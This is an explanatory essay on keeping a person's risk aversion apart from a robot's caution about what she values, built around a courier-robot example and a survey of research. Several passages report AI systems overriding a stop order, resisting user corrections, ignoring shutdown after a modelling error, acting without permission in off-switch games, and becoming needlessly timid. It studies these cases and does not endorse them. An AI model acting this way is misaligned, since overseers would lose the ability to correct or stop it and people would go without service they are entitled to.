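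The result has little bearing on the courier's robot, since neither correction represents a person's attitude to risk. The system also had no equivalent of a detour, because it always had to return one of the 16 answers. Lowering all their scores by the same amount would have left its choice unchanged. Excessive timidity shows up when a system can decline to act or fall back on a safe option, so a test of the two cautions would need to offer one of those choices.

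## How a learner comes to credit its own caution to the person

A robot is too timid if it treats damage as equivalent to 100 minutes when the courier treats it as equivalent to 20, but it can still estimate her tail fraction correctly, at 0.2. That estimate can also become wrong if the robot's own trips enter the records it later uses to re-estimate her attitude to risk. The robot then explains its own detours by inferring that she is more cautious than she is.

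A learner can credit its own caution to the person only if the record does not show who made each choice and the learner keeps re-estimating the person after it starts acting for her. The learner must also use one reward to plan and a different one to interpret the record.

Records of people's behaviour can easily include choices that the system made for them. Rawat and Rust survey ways of inferring preferences from behaviour in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips. When a driver follows the app's directions, the app has chosen the route. If the data include such trips, the model partly learns how the app used to route people.

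### The loop in the yard

Suppose the robot takes over the courier's round, and a log records each day's chance of damage and route under her name. The planner assumes the worst case for damage, 100 minutes, and applies her tail fraction of 0.2. As before, it avoids the yard when the chance of damage is above 1.6%.

After a month, another program refits the model of the courier to that month's log. It uses the point estimate for damage, 20 minutes, and picks the largest tail fraction that fits, the least cautious reading. For someone who puts damage at 20 minutes and switches routes when its chance reaches 1.6%, 4 + (0.016/a) × 20 = 12, so the tail fraction a is 0.04. The planner adopts this fraction but keeps its worst case of 100 minutes, so it now refuses the yard when the chance of damage is above 0.32%. Fitting to that new limit, the next refit gives a tail fraction of 0.008.

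| Month | Tail fraction credited to the courier | Robot refuses the yard above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.32% |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.064% |

The courier herself would still use the yard at any chance up to 8%, which is 125 times the limit in the third month.

Each round multiplies both columns by 20/100, the refit's damage figure divided by the planner's. If the two figures were closer, the columns would shrink more slowly. With the planner's figure set to 25 minutes, the tail fraction would fall to about a tenth of its starting value after ten refits. A planner that is cautious about the reward uses the higher figure, so the courier seems more timid every month. If the planner used the lower figure, the courier would seem bolder instead.

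The refitted model also predicts the log perfectly, including any trips held back for testing, so an engineer who checks it against that log will find nothing wrong.

These figures come from a calculation, and no published experiment appears to have run this loop on a person's attitude to risk. The calculation assumes that each refit uses only the latest month, that the courier never objects, and that the yard's chance of damage is below the robot's limit on some days and above it on others. If that chance never drops below 1%, the robot refuses to use the yard every day from the second month on. The largest fraction that fits a log of only refusals is then 0.025, and the estimate stays there.

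### What stops the loop

If the refit also put damage at 100 minutes, it would recover a tail fraction of 0.2 from the first month's log. The robot would stay too timid but would not get worse.

A joint posterior over damage and tail fraction does better. If the damage is 100 minutes, the courier's switch at 8% implies a tail fraction of 1, not 0.2. A planner that always keeps these numbers paired refuses the yard above 8%, as she does, even if it plans for the worst pair. The limit of 1.6% came from combining the damage figure from one explanation of her behaviour with the tail fraction from another.

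Recording who made each choice removes the false evidence that arises when a learner treats its own choices as the person's. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on the expert's record correctly learns that the opened box contains the prize. If the model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. If it treats that pick as the expert's, it becomes certain that the box contains the prize, when the true probability is still one half.

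Their remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, so the model updates on what followed the action but not on the fact that it chose the action. In the yard, a detour counts as evidence about the courier's tail fraction if she chose it but not if the robot did, though her complaint about a late parcel still counts.

The rule also appears in *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013), which describes a system that infers a person's plans from her actions. Her first action fits two plans, each with a probability of 0.67, since she may be pursuing both. If she then takes a step that only one of the plans needs, the system infers that plan. If the system takes the step for her, the probability stays at 0.67.

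Keeping old data without labels helps less, because it only slows the drift. The courier's own trips through the yard at 5% require a tail fraction of at least 0.125, and the robot's refusals at 2% require one of at most 0.05. No fraction satisfies both, so a program that needs an exact fit would fail, revealing that the log is mixed, while one that allows for slips would produce a compromise estimate. In the standard model with β = 1, the estimated fraction is 0.125 when shortcuts and detours are equally common on 5% days, and 0.098 when there are nine detours for every shortcut.

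### Choices the learner has narrowed

Labelling who made each choice is not enough if the learner has limited the person's options. Suppose the courier drives herself, but a dispatch app hides the yard whenever the robot's planner would reject it. On a 2% day the log correctly shows that she took the detour, but it was her only route, and she would have taken it whatever her attitude to risk. A learner that assumes the yard was also available concludes that her tail fraction is at most 0.05. The log therefore needs to record the available options as well as who chose.

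The options a person really had are her choice set. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, consider people who steer a robot arm with a joystick and cannot keep a coffee cup level. A robot that compares their attempt with every motion the arm could make may conclude that they want to spill coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove four propositions, the first three for a person who always picks the best option she has:

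- A robot that overestimates the choice set becomes more confident than one that knows it, and a robot that underestimates it becomes less confident.
- In the worst case, overestimating leads to certainty about the wrong reward.
- In the worst case, underestimating means that the robot learns nothing and keeps its prior.
- Waiting for the person to demonstrate all her options takes too long. With two options and β = 5, there is at most a 29% chance that she shows the worse one in 50 demonstrations.

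They therefore recommend a small assumed choice set, made up of the person's own demonstrations and variants that are noisier, need fewer inputs or hold the inputs steadier. In their user study, ten students used a two-axis joystick to put rubbish in a bin, stack a marker and carry coffee. The robot inferred a reward closer to the true one with this method than with standard Bayesian IRL or with noisy variants alone, and the students preferred the result. However, the researchers had made the controls inadequate for every task, which ensured that people were doing nearly their best, as the method assumes. The robot would infer the wrong reward from someone who tilted the cup slightly on purpose.

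Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) found the opposite pattern in confidence when they simulated people in four grid worlds for *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. When the person's actual choice set and the robot's assumed one both contained the best demonstration, the robot tended to be overconfident if its assumed set was too small and underconfident if it was too large. The researchers suggest erring towards a large set.

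The first proposition assumes that the person chooses without error, so the observed choice either fits a reward or rules it out. If the learner allows for mistakes, extra options make the observed choice less probable under every reward, and the learner's confidence depends on which rewards see the largest drop. Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations included mistakes and still agreed with the proposition, so whether extra options raise or lower confidence seems to vary with the task.

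The worst result in Freedman and colleagues' tests came when the person chose the worst of all the options the robot thought she had. The robot then inferred the opposite of what she wanted. They note that this cannot happen if the options the robot assumes include all her real ones, as long as she has at least two. The courier with the hidden yard has only one real option. On a 2% day she would have preferred the shortcut, so in the log she appears to choose the worse of two options, and every such trip moves the estimate away from the truth.

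Estimates of risk aversion from insurance data can depend heavily on the assumed choice set. In *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, Barseghyan and Molinari (2023) studied the car insurance choices of 7,736 American households, which could pick from 30 combinations of deductibles. They estimated how much people would pay, beyond the average loss of $50, to avoid a 10% chance of losing $500. For households that follow expected-utility theory, the figure was $111 if the model allowed them to overlook some combinations and $195 if it assumed they had considered all 30. For households that overweight small probabilities, assuming full consideration lowered the figure from $58 to $43. The households were choosing with real money, but Barseghyan and Molinari had to infer which combinations they had considered.

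### Beliefs mistaken for goals

Barseghyan and Molinari also point out that they cannot tell from their data whether a household overweights the chance of an accident or is wrong about it. The courier's robot has the same problem. If it wrongly assumes that she knows the true odds, it must attribute the effects of her mistake to her attitude to risk or her dislike of damage.

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) examine how this error enters a reward learned from comparisons. A person watches two short clips of a robot in a grid and picks the one she prefers. She wants the robot to reach some treasure, and wrongly believes that if it leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right, next to the treasure. So she picks the clip in which the robot moves left. A learner that has the correct model of the grid and assumes she shares it infers that she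 values the left edge for its own sake.

Their alternative scores each clip by the rewards in it plus a separate term for what the person expects to happen afterwards:

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T).

The learner estimates both r and V, and mistaken expectations go into V. Marklund and Van Roy prove that r then ranks complete futures as the person does. They assume that some reward expresses her preferences over complete futures, and that she judges each clip by one consistent picture of what follows, in which the starting point has no lasting effect.

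The test used two simulated people with the same goal, one of whom believed that the grid wraps around. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same place, because the expectations then cancel. The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the test shows that the method can work but not that real people choose this way.

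A learner can also cause the mistaken belief. A courier who watches the robot avoid the yard for a year may conclude that the yard is dangerous and start avoiding it herself. The log can then correctly record who chose and what the options were, even though her caution came from the robot. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a similar trap, in which people come to trust a well-aligned assistant and use it more, and its influence then holds them to the preferences it learned earlier. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions. These drops are consistent with users absorbing a model's views, but neither paper measures attitudes to risk.

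### Evidence from systems that learn while they act

The most direct measurements of such feedback come from recommender systems. A recommendation makes people more likely to rate an item, and the system then infers their tastes from the ratings. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) traces this process and gives an adjustment that provably breaks the feedback loop. *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems* (2021) found the bias in real data, and correcting it reduced prediction errors and made recommendations more varied. These ratings still come from people, whereas the courier's log includes the robot's own actions as if they were hers.

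In shared control, a person steers a robot while the robot guesses the goal and helps. A wrong guess can restrict the behaviour that would have corrected it. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) gives the example of a user who wants to open a drawer when the robot knows only about a notepad and some tape. The robot interprets the user's movements as reaching for the notepad, becomes confident in that guess and resists the user's corrections. In simulations in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020), users who changed their minds after the robot had become confident could no longer steer it to the new goal, because their controls no longer included the necessary movements. Training the controls to keep other goals within reach fixed this.

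A person can break the courier's loop by objecting, but she has to notice the error first. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) argues that users cannot quickly tell that a robot has misread them until its movement clearly departs from what they want. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) found that people gave less input when they could see the robot's guess, in tests with 25 people online and 10 in person. The researchers then changed the learner so that it treated letting go of the controls as a sign of agreement. In a test with 12 people, this version needed fewer inputs in all three kitchen tasks than the original learner, with or without the display.

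By the same reasoning, the courier's silence is stronger evidence of what she wants if the robot shows her the limit it has inferred. Her silence is weak evidence if she has stopped checking because she trusts the robot, and a learner that still counts it as agreement restarts the loop in which it credits its own caution to her.

Robo-advisers, programs that invest on a client's behalf, come closest to the courier's case because they estimate attitudes to risk repeatedly. In the model in *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019), the program either picks a portfolio itself or asks the client to pick one, which takes up her time. It updates its estimate of her risk aversion only from the choices she makes, so its own trades never count as evidence about her. The drawback is that it must act on an old estimate between questions.

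Wang and Wong (2026), in *PreFER*, instead let the client score the program's recommendations. The program generates these by a known method, so it can account for its own influence on the data. They prove that accurate scores, combined with feedback on whether the advice is too cautious or too bold, identify the client's risk aversion under one standard type of utility function. When scores are noisy, the program aims only for advice that scores above the client's threshold of acceptance. If a client tolerates slightly overcautious advice, the program could therefore slightly overestimate the client's risk aversion and carry that estimate into the next period. The work is purely theoretical, so how often this would happen with real clients is unknown.

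## How confusing the two cautions can hide a real danger

Confusing the person's caution with the learner's can make a robot reckless as well as timid. A designer may see that the model of the courier is risk-averse and conclude that the robot needs no caution of its own. Or the robot may mistake the courier's well-founded fear for a dislike of risk, and plan as if there were no danger.

### Caution about the wrong risk

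Suppose workers resurface the yard with a coating that stains every parcel that crosses it. Nothing else can go wrong there now, and the shortcut still takes 4 minutes. The robot has never seen how the courier reacts to a stained parcel. Its posterior puts probability 0.9 on stains not mattering to her and 0.1 on a stain being as bad as 50 lost minutes. Whichever is true, the outcome is certain, so the shortcut costs either 4 minutes or 54. The worst fifth of a certain cost is that same cost, so her tail fraction of 0.2 makes no difference:

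| | Average over the posterior | Worst fifth of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Average over chance outcomes | 9 | 29 |
| Worst fifth over chance outcomes | 9 | 29 |

The detour takes 12 minutes. A robot that shares the courier's dislike of risk but plans using the average of its posterior will cross the coating, just as a risk-neutral robot would. It will avoid the coating only if it is cautious about the reward.

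Crossing may still be reasonable. It saves 8 minutes if stains don't matter and loses 42 if they do, so by the robot's probabilities it saves 3 minutes on average. But the designer believes the robot has some protection against the 42-minute loss, and it has none. Tests with accidents would not reveal this, because in those tests the robot turns back at an 8% chance of damage, as the courier does. The cautious robots in Lavaland avoided unfamiliar terrain because they planned for the worst case in their posterior, and they had no model of a risk-averse engineer.

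If a designer applied the courier's tail fraction to all the combinations of reward and outcome at once, the figure here would be 29. The robot's protection against its own ignorance would then depend on how risk-averse the courier is. With a risk-neutral courier, the figure would drop back to 9 and the robot would cross, even though it would have no more information about stains.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) raises the same objection to risk-averse learning in general. CVaR guards against bad outcomes once the learner has settled on a probability distribution, but existing methods ignore doubt about the distribution itself, so they may fail where the learner knows least. The paper proposes combining CVaR with a credal set, a set of distributions that the learner considers possible.

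Even where chance is the only danger, a small tail fraction does not guarantee careful behaviour. Gagne and Dayan simulated agents in a grid with lava along the bottom edge. Agents earned 3 points for leaving on the right, lost 2 for quitting on the left, and lost 15 for falling into the lava. Moves to the right were twice as likely to slip downwards. With a tail fraction of 0.18, an agent that applied CVaR again at every step, on top of its later risk assessments, quit at once. An agent that judged everything from the starting point kept heading right even in the row beside the lava. It had already counted being in that row as part of the bad tail, so it took more risk there than it would have if it had started there.

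### Predicting people and serving them

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) gave robots a model of people based on cumulative prospect theory and compared it with the standard, risk-neutral model. In this theory, people weigh losses more heavily than gains, overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

In their driving study, 30 people recruited online imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, while stopping would make them late and cost a smaller sum. The chance of the light turning red was either 5% or 95%. The researchers also varied how much participants knew about the odds and whether they had to decide within 8 seconds. In every condition, most people stopped, although accelerating had the better average outcome at 5%. The prospect-theory model predicted the choices better, entirely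 because of the 5% condition, with a log divergence from the real choices of −5.7 against −3.3 (lower is better).

The second task was to stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most of the 50 online participants preferred the stable tower, and ten people who worked with the real arm built it in 75% of trials. The standard model predicted that they would build the unstable tower, so the arm often reached for the cup they wanted. When the arm used a model based on prospect theory, it interfered less, and the person and the arm finished sooner.

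In both tasks the researchers used the model to predict what a person would do. Kwon and colleagues stress that this is different from making the robot itself risk-averse. The robot also has to know the true odds and rewards behind the person's decision, so in the study it had no uncertainty about the reward that would call for caution. Its success is therefore not evidence of how such a robot would treat stained parcels.

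A good prediction also does not determine what the robot should do if it acts for the person. If the arm built a tower alone, it could choose the stable one, which gives up 1 point in 21 on average to avoid an 80% chance of earning nothing. Many people would stand by that choice. The yellow light is harder to judge. In the fitted model, drivers stopped because they overestimated both the chance of a red light and the cost of running one. But the experiment counted only a $500 ticket. A driver who was also thinking of a collision had a good reason to stop, and the model could only represent that reason as a distortion.

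Prospect theory predicts both gambling and caution. In a maze game with 17 players, 12 chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2 points, although the gamble averages only 1.25 points. In another choice, 15 of the 17 took the safer option although it had the lower average. A robot that adopted prospect theory's model of people as its goal would sometimes take long shots on a person's behalf, so a designer cannot rely on the model to keep the robot safe. *Humanline* proposes training language models on outputs sampled according to how likely people perceive them to be, which makes people's distorted sense of probability part of what the system optimises.

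### A justified fear explained away

Suppose the robot learns from a different courier, who is risk-neutral and considers damage as bad as losing 100 minutes. She too switches to the detour at 8%. The robot assumes a tail fraction of 0.2 and so infers a penalty of 20 minutes. If it planned with both figures, it would choose the same routes she does. But an engineer who regards risk aversion as a bias may keep the 20 minutes and drop the tail fraction, hoping to serve the courier's real interests better than her own choices do.

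The robot then counts the shortcut as 4 + 20p minutes, where p is the chance of damage, and uses it until p reaches 40%. When p is 20%, the robot counts the shortcut as 8 minutes, but by her valuation it is equivalent to 24. Each trip leaves her 12 minutes worse off than the detour would, because the engineer corrected for a bias she never had.

The correction would help if she really put damage at 20 minutes and agreed that her extra caution was a mistake. Whether to make it depends on how likely that is:

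| Chance of damage | Minutes saved if her caution is a bias | Minutes lost if damage is worth 100 | Probability of bias needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 2 | 25% |
| 20% | 4 | 12 | 75% |
| 30% | 2 | 22 | 92% |

The last column gives the probability that the courier is biased at which the robot breaks even on average. As the yard becomes more dangerous, the correction saves less and risks more. An engineer who is 80% sure that the courier is biased should send the robot through the yard when the danger is 20%, but not when it is 30%.

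Her choices between these routes cannot provide that confidence, because a risk-averse courier would make the same choices. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe the same obstacle in experiments with people. Researchers who are wrong about someone's biases will also misread what that person wants, and nothing in the experiment will reveal the mistake. Chan and colleagues therefore simulated people whose rewards they knew.

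In these simulations, treating a biased person as prone to random mistakes could be worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the prior. A model with the right type of bias and only roughly the right strength was often good enough. But both findings concern people who have the bias. The courier is risk-neutral, and because the robot assumes she is biased, it underestimates the damage by a factor of five.

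Suppose she objects by ordering the robot to stop as it enters the yard on a 20% day. According to its model, a risk-averse courier who puts damage at 20 minutes would give the same order, so the order gives the robot no reason to change its estimate, and it drives on.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied when a robot should override such an order in *Should Robots be Obedient?* They prove that if the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct, a robot that infers what she wants from her orders does better than one that always obeys. In simulations, a robot whose model left out features she cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than a blindly obedient one, so they recommend erring towards a more complex model.

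Like Skalse and Abate, they find that misjudging the person's reliability does no harm by itself, provided the robot acts on the single reward that best fits her orders. This is because the mistake multiplies every weight in that reward by the same factor, which leaves the best action unchanged. A wrong tail fraction does change the best action, because it alters the damage penalty but not the value of a minute.

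Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their test. For each order, it finds the reward that best explains that order alone and checks whether it would have followed the order under that reward. If it often would not have, the robot goes on obeying after the trial. The check would miss the problem in the yard, because a high enough damage penalty can always explain a single refusal.

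A system that learns what people value may also ignore a shutdown command if its representation of the reward contains a sign error, as *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows. The paper argues that many other modelling errors could have similar effects, and that learning people's values does not replace a working shutdown button.

### When the courier knows more than the robot

People may also avoid a place because they know something about it that the robot doesn't. Suppose a risk-neutral courier counts damage as a loss of only 20 minutes, but knows that the robot's sensors miss most of the forklifts, so the true chance of damage is five times the robot's reading. She turns back at a reading of 8%, because the true chance is then 40%, and her choices look the same in the robot's log as those of the other two couriers. If the engineer again corrects for a bias, which this courier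 doesn't have, the robot will enter the yard at a reading of 20%, when damage is certain.

This mistake is easier to discover than a mistake about what she values. When the reading is 2%, she takes the shortcut and damages a parcel on one trip in ten, so a robot that compares her accident record with its readings can find the error before it makes any deliveries. The robot could not learn from any accident record that another courier minds damage as much as losing 100 minutes.

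Her knowledge also affects whether the robot will stop when it should. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure a system learning a person's reward shuts down when a vigilant person would want it to. One condition is that the system knows what the person has observed. This condition fails here because she has seen the forklifts and the robot hasn't.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that always deferring to the person is not the best answer either. In the game, a person and an assistant want the same thing but have different information. If one knows everything the other knows, that one can decide alone. The difficult cases are when each knows something the other does not.

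In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system. The assistant knows which version its code works on. The four combinations are equally likely:

| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code scores 0. If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve only on version 2, which scores 1 on average. If the assistant runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, the average score rises to 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes acts without permission, even though the person is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty. Giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the best assistant defer less often.

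The best assistant in this example takes into account what the person may know. The courier's robot doesn't, because it has already attributed her refusal to her temperament. If it allowed that she might know something, it would treat a refusal at a reading of 20% as evidence about the yard as well as about her.

### A formal case for pessimism

None of these models of the courier would protect the robot against a danger that she has never shown it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a learner that has such protection. The learner keeps a posterior over world models that predict observations and rewards. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability exceeds a chosen fraction β, then follows the plan with the best worst case among them. On the stained parcels, a learner with β = 0.85 would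 consider only the harmless possibility and cross. With β = 0.95, it would also consider the 50-minute penalty and take the detour.

The learner can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a trusted person. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and works out how well the mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this result beats the learner's own worst case by a random margin, or if that worst case is zero.

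Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is high enough, this learner will probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to name the event or know how to recognise it. For any such event, there is a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. Until then, no observation can distinguish this model from the true one, so the ratio c of their posterior probabilities doesn't change. With a high enough β, the model stays among those the learner considers. The worst case for causing the event is then zero reward, so the learner does something else or asks the mentor.

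The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the prior probability of the true model. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping this bound below 5% requires the learner to consider models that cover 99.99995% of its posterior. Letting the mentor act for a while first can bring w close to 1, and then 99.995% is enough.

This protection depends on the mentor's past actions, not their attitude to risk. A mentor who was indifferent to risk but never did anything disastrous would provide it just as well, so a designer cannot replace the protection with a model of a risk-averse person. Once the mentor has caused an event, that event has a precedent and the guarantee no longer covers it.

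The learner can outperform its mentor rather than just imitate it. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails only a half. The learner ends up choosing heads more than half the time. In general, its performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero.

These results come with serious drawbacks. The calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of models, and the performance guarantee doesn't cover how long the learner takes to catch up. Like other worst-case planners, the learner passes up the pot of gold, so it depends on its mentor to try anything new. Cohen and Hutter also mention an experimental study by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good. Their learner observes its rewards directly, whereas the courier's robot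 has to infer them from what she does.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness in the performance guarantee, which compares the learner with the mentor only from the state the learner has reached. If the learner has already made an irreparable mistake, after which every action is equally bad, it counts as doing as well as the mentor. The theorem about unprecedented events still shows that such a mistake is unlikely.

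Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner with a mentor who starts from the same place and makes all the decisions. They prove that the average shortfall per step can fall to zero while requests for help become rarer and rarer, provided that what the learner finds out in one situation carries over to similar ones. Their bound on the average shortfall shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/T^(1/(2n+2)) after T steps, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1 and about 4 million times as many when n is 10.

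*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) later applied the same pessimism to systems that imitate a trusted person. It examines the common practice of penalising a system in training for straying from such an imitation. If the imitator uses its full posterior, the system can exploit odd actions that the imitator can't confidently rule out. A pessimistic imitator rules out anything the person might never do, but it sometimes has to leave the choice to a human. This continuing need for oversight may be a significant drawback, according to the paper.

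*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses a similar set of probable theories to check whether an action is safe. If every theory in the set puts the probability of harm below a threshold, the true probability is very unlikely to exceed it. But a theory that predicts harm and one that predicts only recorded harm can fit the same data, and the paper gives no reason to expect the posterior to favour the first. A robot that learned about stains only from complaints could pass this check and still ruin parcels for customers who never complain.

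## Ways to keep the two cautions separate

A robot with a single setting for caution cannot copy the courier's dislike of risk and also choose how cautious to be when it is unsure what she values. Economists and machine-learning researchers have built models with two settings, but someone still has to find the right value for the courier's setting and decide whether the robot should honour it.

### One curve for known odds, another for unknown odds

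Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published the smooth ambiguity model in 2005. It describes a person who faces chances and is unsure what the chances are. As Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, sets it out, the model has three parts: a utility curve u for outcomes with known odds, a belief μ that gives a probability to each possible set of odds, and another curve φ for the person's attitude to not knowing which set is right. The person values an option f at

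Σ μ(p) · φ(E_p[u(f)]),

where the sum runs over the possible sets of odds p. She works out her expected utility under each set, passes each result through φ, and averages.

Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains either 25 or 75 red ones, with equal probability, and a red ball wins a prize with a utility of 1. The expected utility of a draw is then either 0.25 or 0.75. If φ is a straight line, the urn is worth 0.5, the same as an urn known to be half red. If φ is the square root, the average value of φ is (0.5 + 0.866) / 2 = 0.683, which corresponds to an expected utility of 0.47. The person then prefers the known urn, as people did in Ellsberg's experiment, and this preference comes entirely from φ.

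A learner can borrow this structure by putting possible rewards in place of possible odds. On a 5% day, when the robot gives probability 0.8 to damage being worth 20 minutes and 0.2 to 40, the courier's tail fraction of 0.2 takes the place of the inner curve. She would value the shortcut at 9 minutes under one reward and 14 under the other. The robot's own curve goes on the outside, here in the form of the entropic risk with coefficient l:

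(1/l) × log(0.8 · e^(9l) + 0.2 · e^(14l)).

With l close to zero, the shortcut counts as 10 minutes. It counts as 11.3 with l = 0.5 and 12.4 with l = 1, and the figure approaches 14 as l grows. The robot switches to the 12-minute detour when l passes about 0.76. The designer can choose any point in this range without changing the courier's tail fraction.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis apply a curve of this kind to a learner's ignorance. In their simulated option-pricing task, a coefficient of −0.001 produced overly cautious behaviour, while −0.01 and −0.1 produced behaviour much like that of an ordinary risk-neutral program. This order is the reverse of what it should be, because a coefficient further below zero means more caution in their formula. Training noise may have mattered more than the coefficient, so having a separate setting for this caution does not necessarily make it possible to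 adjust it predictably.

Ozbek asks which choices would reveal each part of the model. Choices between lotteries with known odds reveal u. To find the rest, an experimenter raises the payoff slightly in one state of the world, lowers it in another, and looks for the ratio of the two changes at which the person is indifferent. If both states belong to the same possible set of odds, one ratio leaves her indifferent to small transfers in either direction, and that ratio gives the relative probabilities of the two states. If they belong to different sets, the bend in φ disrupts this indifference, and the compensation she then requires shows how likely she thinks each set is and how strongly φ bends.

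This works only if each state is compatible with just one set of odds, the person considers every state possible, and φ is not a straight line. If φ were straight, transfers would balance everywhere and the sets would look alike. The work is theoretical, and it requires exact indifference, which people rarely report.

People's attitude to unknown odds may also change with their circumstances. Ozbek cites experiments by Baillon and Placido (2019) in which people tended to become less averse to ambiguity as they became better off. The full model can be used to determine whether their beliefs or their attitude changed. A simpler model in Ozbek (2026), *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*, uses ordinary bets to infer the weight a person gives to each event, but a change in that weight may reflect a change in beliefs, attitude, or both. If the courier grew bolder after a pay rise, the robot could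 not tell from her bets alone whether she thought the yard was safer or had stopped minding the uncertainty.

All of these experiments measure the courier's own caution. They can't measure how cautious the robot should be about her reward, because the designer decides that and it can't be inferred from her behaviour. A designer who fits φ to the courier and then applies it to the robot's uncertainty about her reward is mistaking her caution for the robot's. A complete model would have three settings: her attitude to known odds, her attitude to unknown odds, and the robot's attitude to its own uncertainty about her reward.

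### Composite and additive risk

Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *SENTINEL*, define a composite risk for systems that learn by trial and error:

composite risk = ρ_E(ρ_A(Z | θ)).

Z is the total reward and θ is one possible model of the environment. The inner measure ρ_A applies to chance outcomes under each model, and the outer measure ρ_E applies to the spread of those results across the models the learner considers possible. Eriksson and colleagues prove that if both measures are coherent, the composite is too. With a tail fraction of 0.2 for both measures, this rule gave the 14 minutes for the yard in the two-by-two table.

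Earlier systems added a penalty for chance to a penalty for ignorance, usually measuring both as variances. Eriksson and colleagues prove that when coherent measures replace the variances, the sum equals a composite whose outer measure is the plain average, so it adds nothing for the learner's ignorance and gives 10 minutes for the yard. This result depends on their definition of the penalty for chance as the average risk of the separate models minus the risk of the averaged model. Simply adding the table's two separate increases to its baseline would give 10.8 minutes. The robot goes through the yard under either sum, but the composite sends it round.

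Eriksson and colleagues favour the composite partly because they found it closer to the total risk. They drew mixtures of 100 normal distributions and computed the CVaR of each whole mixture. The additive figure always understated this risk, by most at small tail fractions, and the composite was closer. The yard example gives the opposite result. If the robot lists every combination of reward and outcome on the 5% day, the worst fifth of the list averages 10 minutes, which is exactly the additive figure, and the composite overshoots by 4 minutes. So a designer should choose the composite rule to get both precautions, not to estimate the total better.

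The main test used a simulated five-lane motorway with ten other cars. Four learners each trained on about a third of the data, and their disagreement served as the measure of ignorance.

| Four-learner system | Average score | Average of worst quarter | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 26.6 | 20.9 | 617 |
| Additive risk | 26.8 | 21.5 | 646 |
| Composite risk | 27.4 | 24.2 | 341 |

Composite risk nearly halved the crashes. Additive risk did no better than no caution, within the margin of error, which fits the theorem that additive risk does not account for the learner's ignorance. But the comparison did not include a system that is cautious about its ignorance and neutral about chance, so it does not show whether both cautions are needed or only caution about ignorance. It also gives little information about timidity, because the score penalises unsafe driving and a crash ends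 the run. The four learners are also only a coarse approximation of a posterior. If they are weighted equally, every tail fraction up to 0.25 selects only the most pessimistic one.

### A single aversion to both

*One Risk to Rule Them All* takes the opposite view, that one aversion should cover both chance and ignorance because a bad outcome is bad whichever causes it. Using one aversion also makes the system simpler. The method trains several models of the environment on a fixed dataset and pools their predictions. For each action, it draws a set of possible next states from the pool, shifts probability towards the worst of them, and trains the policy on the result. Where data are scarce, the models' predictions spread out, and the policy learns to avoid those areas.

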